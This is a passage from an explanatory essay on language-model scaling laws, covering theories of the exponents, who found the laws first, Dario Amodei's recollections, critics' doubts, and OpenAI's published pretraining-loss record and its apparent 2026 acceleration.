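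Liu and Gore propose the opposite explanation, in which the exponents hardly depend on the text. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function. As the predictions sharpen, the corrections to the network shrink, and Liu and Gore calculate that the loss then falls as the number of training steps to the power −1/3. When a model sees each text only once, more data means more steps, so the data exponent is also about 1/3. They argue separately that the loss falls in inverse proportion to a network's width and to its depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so the exponent is 1/3 for model size and, when compute is divided optimally between model size and data, 1/6 for compute.

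DeepMind's results agree well with this. The published data exponent was 0.28 and the refitted one 0.37, on either side of 1/3. Results from the smaller models trained by the MIT team and by Porian and colleagues agree less well, with compute exponents of about 0.09 to 0.11 after subtracting a floor. But Liu and Gore claim only that their formula holds for large, well-trained networks. Their explanation also fits the early learning curves poorly. Researchers in those experiments often trained for many passes until the error on held-out examples stopped falling, so the networks probably weren't limited by a shortage of training steps.

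Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts a higher exponent for simple stories than for encyclopedia articles, while Liu and Gore's theory predicts about the same exponent for both. The predicted difference is 0.044, with an uncertainty of about 0.03, so these two collections are too similar to show which theory is right.

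## 2014 to 2026: what people expected from scale

A learning curve describes the error on one task. To forecast what future AI systems could do, people had to make assumptions that went beyond these curves, so researchers who had seen much the same measurements expected very different things.

### Predictions made at the time

Researchers at Baidu kept their expectations close to the tasks they were working on. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues ended their 2015 Deep Speech 2 paper by predicting that a single system would soon transcribe speech better than people do in most situations. Two years later, Hestness and colleagues began their study of four fields by citing the common belief that larger training sets and models would "result in better products". In 2019 they made equally practical forecasts for hardware designers.

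Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist and a co-author of both Deep Speech papers, promoted scale more publicly than almost anyone. He compared AI to a rocket, with large neural networks as the engine and data as the fuel. Yet in 2015 he said fears of superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) were overblown, and likened them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He reasoned that the useful systems of the day relied on supervised learning, in which people supply inputs and the right answers. Such a system learns one narrow mapping, such as from sound to letters.

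This argument was clearly right for Deep Speech, which would have learned only to transcribe however much audio it was given. It applies less well to a network that predicts text, because text needs no labelling and covers nearly every subject.

In a December 2014 talk on translation with LSTMs, Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, argued that a large network with about ten layers can do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He concluded that with a large dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". His claim covered many kinds of task, but only those that require quick judgements. He gave no exponent or amount of data that would let anyone check it.

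OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might well continue for some years, and argued that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Growth soon slowed, and Sevilla and colleagues later measured a doubling time of about six months. At that rate, computation grows 256-fold in four years, compared with about 18,000-fold at the earlier rate.

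### What Amodei remembers

Dario Amodei has described in several interviews how his work on speech led him to a broader belief about AI. In 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Baidu had asked his group to build the best speech recogniser it could and had given it plenty of data and GPUs. He added layers to a recurrent network, trained it for longer, and tried new data with fewer repetitions. He saw consistent patterns but at first assumed they were specific to speech.

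Shortly before OpenAI started at the end of 2015, Amodei met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern he had seen was general. He says he later saw it in robotics and in the video game Dota.

Dario Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, 2024) that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense of the trend. The Deep Speech 2 paper, however, reports error rates for five training set sizes and states a power law. The two accounts are consistent if he was thinking of his first experiments, in late 2014 and early 2015. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so his name coming first does not indicate who ran the data experiment.

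Amodei says he became convinced "somewhere between 2014 and 2017". In both interviews he gives much of the credit to GPT-1, an OpenAI language model by Alec Radford and others. After learning to predict text, GPT-1 needed only a little more training to do well on other language tasks, and Amodei concluded that predicting text was "halfway to everywhere".

He also wrote his view down in a document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In early 2026 he described its contents to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Its thesis was that clever new methods matter little compared with about seven ingredients:

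- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that still works at very large scale
- normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable (he counts these as two)

Data breadth is an important item on this list because no one could have inferred it from the Baidu curves. For those curves, Hestness and colleagues had shuffled each dataset so that every portion had the same mixture.

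Amodei dates the document to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He worked at OpenAI and could have seen results before the release, so he may be remembering two moments as one. It is safest to say that he held this view by about mid-2018, before GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Amodei's accounts of how sure he was also differ. He told Fridman that he had conviction by 2017, but told Patel that it was 50/50 when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019". He may have been answering different questions, since someone can be convinced that larger models will handle many tasks and still doubt that they will match human experts. Interviewers also choose whom to ask with hindsight. They ask Amodei about 2014 because his bet succeeded, and seldom ask researchers who were equally sure of something else.

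### Who found scaling laws first

Whether Baidu discovered scaling laws before OpenAI depends on which law one means. Some people in the field argue that it did, and the debate reached the press in *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* Amodei, who worked at both companies, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group's early 2020 paper "first showed it" for language.

| Result | Early publication |
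|---|---|
| Power law with a floor, used to forecast a small neural network's error | Cortes and colleagues, Bell Labs, 1993 |
| Power law in data for a large speech network | Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, Baidu, 2015 |
| Power laws in data for four fields, including language, and for the best model size | Hestness and colleagues, Baidu, 2017 |
| One formula for data and model size | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 |
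| Power law in compute for language, and a rule for dividing a compute budget | Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020 |

Amodei is mistaken if "it" means that a language model's loss follows a power law in the amount of text, because Baidu had published this for both words and characters more than two years earlier. If he means the law for compute, the OpenAI paper has the stronger claim to being first. That law also had the greater effect on what companies built, because they could use it to decide how to spend a budget. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the Baidu study and went beyond it by varying compute.

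### Whether the loss keeps falling

Forecasting general ability from a learning curve requires three assumptions. The loss must keep falling as developers add resources. It must fall for every kind of text, including kinds the early studies never tested. And a lower loss must bring skills people care about.

Sceptics doubted the first premise because data or money might run out, or the method might reach its limits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning needed too much data and performed badly on anything unlike its training examples. He thought it would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues forecast that the computing would become unaffordable.

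GPT-3 was the first large test of the scaling trend. Its loss stayed close to the trend of earlier, smaller models over roughly another hundredfold increase in compute. This resolved the worry that the curve was about to flatten, but it could not show how much further the trend would continue.

Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that there is "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years will resemble the last ten. He compared model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. The speech and translation networks that stopped improving fit this comparison, because they were too small for their data. He thought a shortage of text was possible but expected developers to get around it, for instance by using model-generated text.

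In 2023, he had also told Patel that if scaling stopped, a likely reason would be the wrong architecture, and that LSTMs would have had a different slope. Later comparisons of LSTMs with Transformers support his claim about the slope, at least for error plotted against compute. So the premise included a bet that researchers would find a network that improved with size, since not every network would.

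By November 2026 the loss of the largest language models was still falling. Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's newly published measurements as confirmation of this in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss must level off eventually, but no developer has shown that it has.

### Whether this holds for text of every kind

The Baidu team took both the training and test sentences for its language models from one collection of news text. A model could improve steadily on such a test without getting better at, say, dialogue or computer code.

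Amodei recalls that narrow training data limited early models. GPT-1 learned from a small collection of fiction, perhaps a billion words, and by his account improvement on such a collection did not carry over well to other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit, and he told Patel that the model began to generalise only with this broader mixture. Measurements by Kaplan and colleagues support this part of his account. They also tested their web-trained models on books and Wikipedia, where the losses fell in step with the loss on web text and stayed above it by a nearly constant amount.

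Later in 2020, OpenAI researchers found the same pattern for images, video and mathematics. Many people saw robotics as a counterexample. Amodei replied that the pattern was the same within the available data, and that robot data was simply hard to collect. Even if he is right about the pattern, a forecast of what ten times the data would achieve is no use to a team that can't collect it.

### Whether a lower loss brings useful skills

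Critics of language models objected most strongly to the third premise. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages perfectly. When one islander asks for help building a weapon against a bear, the octopus cannot give a useful answer, because it has never connected words with things.

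They also tested GPT-2, which could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no pure language model would be able to solve such problems. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper weeks before theirs appeared at a conference, added two-digit numbers correctly every time when given a few examples. This specific prediction failed almost at once. The general argument about meaning is harder to test, because its supporters can attribute any particular skill to sophisticated imitation.

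The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the opposing case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A network that predicts text first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then facts, and its loss falls quickly. It can reduce the small remaining loss only by following an argument, keeping track of who knows what, or working out an answer. On this view, the last small improvements require most of what people call intelligence. Amodei gave Patel similar examples. To continue a story in which Chuck moves an object while Mary is out of the room, a model has to keep track of what Mary believes.

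This explains why predicting text might teach useful skills, but not when those skills will appear. Amodei compared the loss to the average weather, which is easy to forecast, and a particular ability to the weather on one day. Two small calculations show why a particular ability is harder to forecast than the loss.

The first concerns rare but decisive words. Suppose that one token in a thousand determines whether a computer program works, and that a better model raises the probability it gives to the right token there from 50% to 99%. Its average loss falls by

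0.001·ln(0.99/0.50) ≈ 0.0007 nats

which would be invisible on any learning curve. Yet if the model picks tokens according to their probabilities, it now gets that token right almost every time, where before it failed half the time.

Tests that give no credit for partial progress can hide steady improvement. Amodei observed that the probability of a correct sum can climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before a model gives the right answer. The model's loss on that answer halves, from 13.8 to 6.9 nats, but its score on an arithmetic test stays at zero. GPT-3's results were uneven in this way. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right only about half the time, while the full version made no mistakes. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the full version did no better than guessing.

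Later studies found that such irregular cases are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

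### What the loss leaves out

Today's models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text, which produces the base model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful results, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. Researchers plot the loss of the base model only.

Capability can improve greatly with little change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. They scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the products became far more capable.

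Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much of the recent improvement happens outside pretraining. The study covered 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than anything in its training data and corrected for the different ways in which models divide text into tokens. The measure of ability was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ivanov then fitted

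ability = a + b·(loss of the base model) + c·(release date)

The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores, so loss and release date together predicted ability well. The constant c was 6.9 points a year, which is how fast finished models' scores rose among models with the same base-model loss. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

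The result held whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov points out that it may not apply to the leading companies' private models, and 18 months is a short period. The apparent effect of release date could also come from anything else that changed over time. Even so, the result shows why both sides of the old argument had evidence, since a lower loss is associated with greater ability, but ability also rises a good deal when the loss doesn't fall.

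It is less clear whether reinforcement learning has dependable scaling curves of its own. Amodei told Patel that scores on mathematics contests rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same on many other tasks. Patel objected that no scaling law for this kind of training is publicly known. A straight line of this kind must end at the test's top score, as must the 2017 lines for translation and image scores.

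### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a lot of data. This is close to what Amodei says he believed in 2017, but Pachocki's post supports it with OpenAI's private measurements of its base models' loss on a sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures in nats per token.

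| Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", still to come |

The whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Branwen's argument would lead one to expect such a small difference between the two. But Pachocki could link a loss of 0.76 to mathematics only after the model had produced the results. The forecast in the last row doesn't specify a skill that anyone could check.

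Pachocki wants each company to adopt limits based partly on loss, and not to cross one until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study at OpenAI and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. One drawback, as Lorica summarises it, is that companies that could not lower the loss would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most.

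### A sevenfold change of pace

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at the AI evaluation group METR, plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models by release date and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

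The earlier rate of 0.022 a year is an average over uneven progress. It adds up to only about 0.07 over the roughly three years before the break, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. So the loss dropped early, stayed nearly level until the end of 2025, and then dropped again. The factor of seven compares the recent fall with an average over the early drop and the plateau, and two straight lines are only one way to summarise this history.

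Some of the shape may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged having only a small amount of held-out code. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the same text contains fewer of them, so the same total loss gives a higher loss per token. If uncorrected, this could have hidden some progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on this test. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little, at least for open models.

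If the acceleration is real, whether it lasts depends on its cause. A LessWrong contributor, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that in early 2026 two years' worth of research produced results in one model. The company could then quickly increase model size several times with computing power it had not yet used. If so, some of the recent speed comes from catching up, and progress should slow. gw offers this ordinary explanation as the default, not as established fact. Pachocki, by contrast, wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

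### What this means for extending a fixed curve

If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law in compute predicts that the loss falls by a constant percentage each year, or by a smaller percentage as it nears a floor, so the yearly drop in nats should shrink. For that drop to grow sevenfold, compute must have grown faster, the methods or data must have improved, or the measurement must have changed.

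An example shows how a fixed curve can be right about a long period and wrong about nearly every year in it. Take the exponent of 0.05 that OpenAI measured for compute in 2020, start from GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 in late 2022, and let compute grow fourfold a year, which is the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had found for notable systems:

loss after t years = 0.99·4^(−0.05·t)

This gives about 0.79 in early 2026, when OpenAI's models were still near 0.9, and 0.75 in late 2026, when the mathematics model reached 0.76. The close match is partly luck, because the exponent comes from web text rather than OpenAI's code, the calculation leaves out all improvements in method, and OpenAI's compute in these years isn't public. A forecaster who trusted this curve would have looked badly wrong for most of three years and then almost exactly right, but would have missed the largest fall in the record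 by switching to an extension of the plateau at the end of 2025.

The plot has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka wished it showed training computation instead. If the points then fell on one line, the acceleration would come from using more computation. If the recent models fell below the older models' line, OpenAI would have found a better method, the kind of improvement that Hestness and colleagues described in 2017 as lowering the whole curve.

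Better training methods and data have made a large difference in open research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the training texts differed, they could not compare losses fairly, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newer methods helped as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 model needed about 1/44 of the compute to match a 2019 model.

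Their largest runs used about 30,000 times less computation than GPT-3, so the figures may differ for today's models. Still, the figures suggest that a curve fitted in 2019 would have been too pessimistic by 2025 even if its exponent was correct, mostly because the training text had improved. The early learning curves could not have shown this, because each was measured by varying only the amount of data, not its source.
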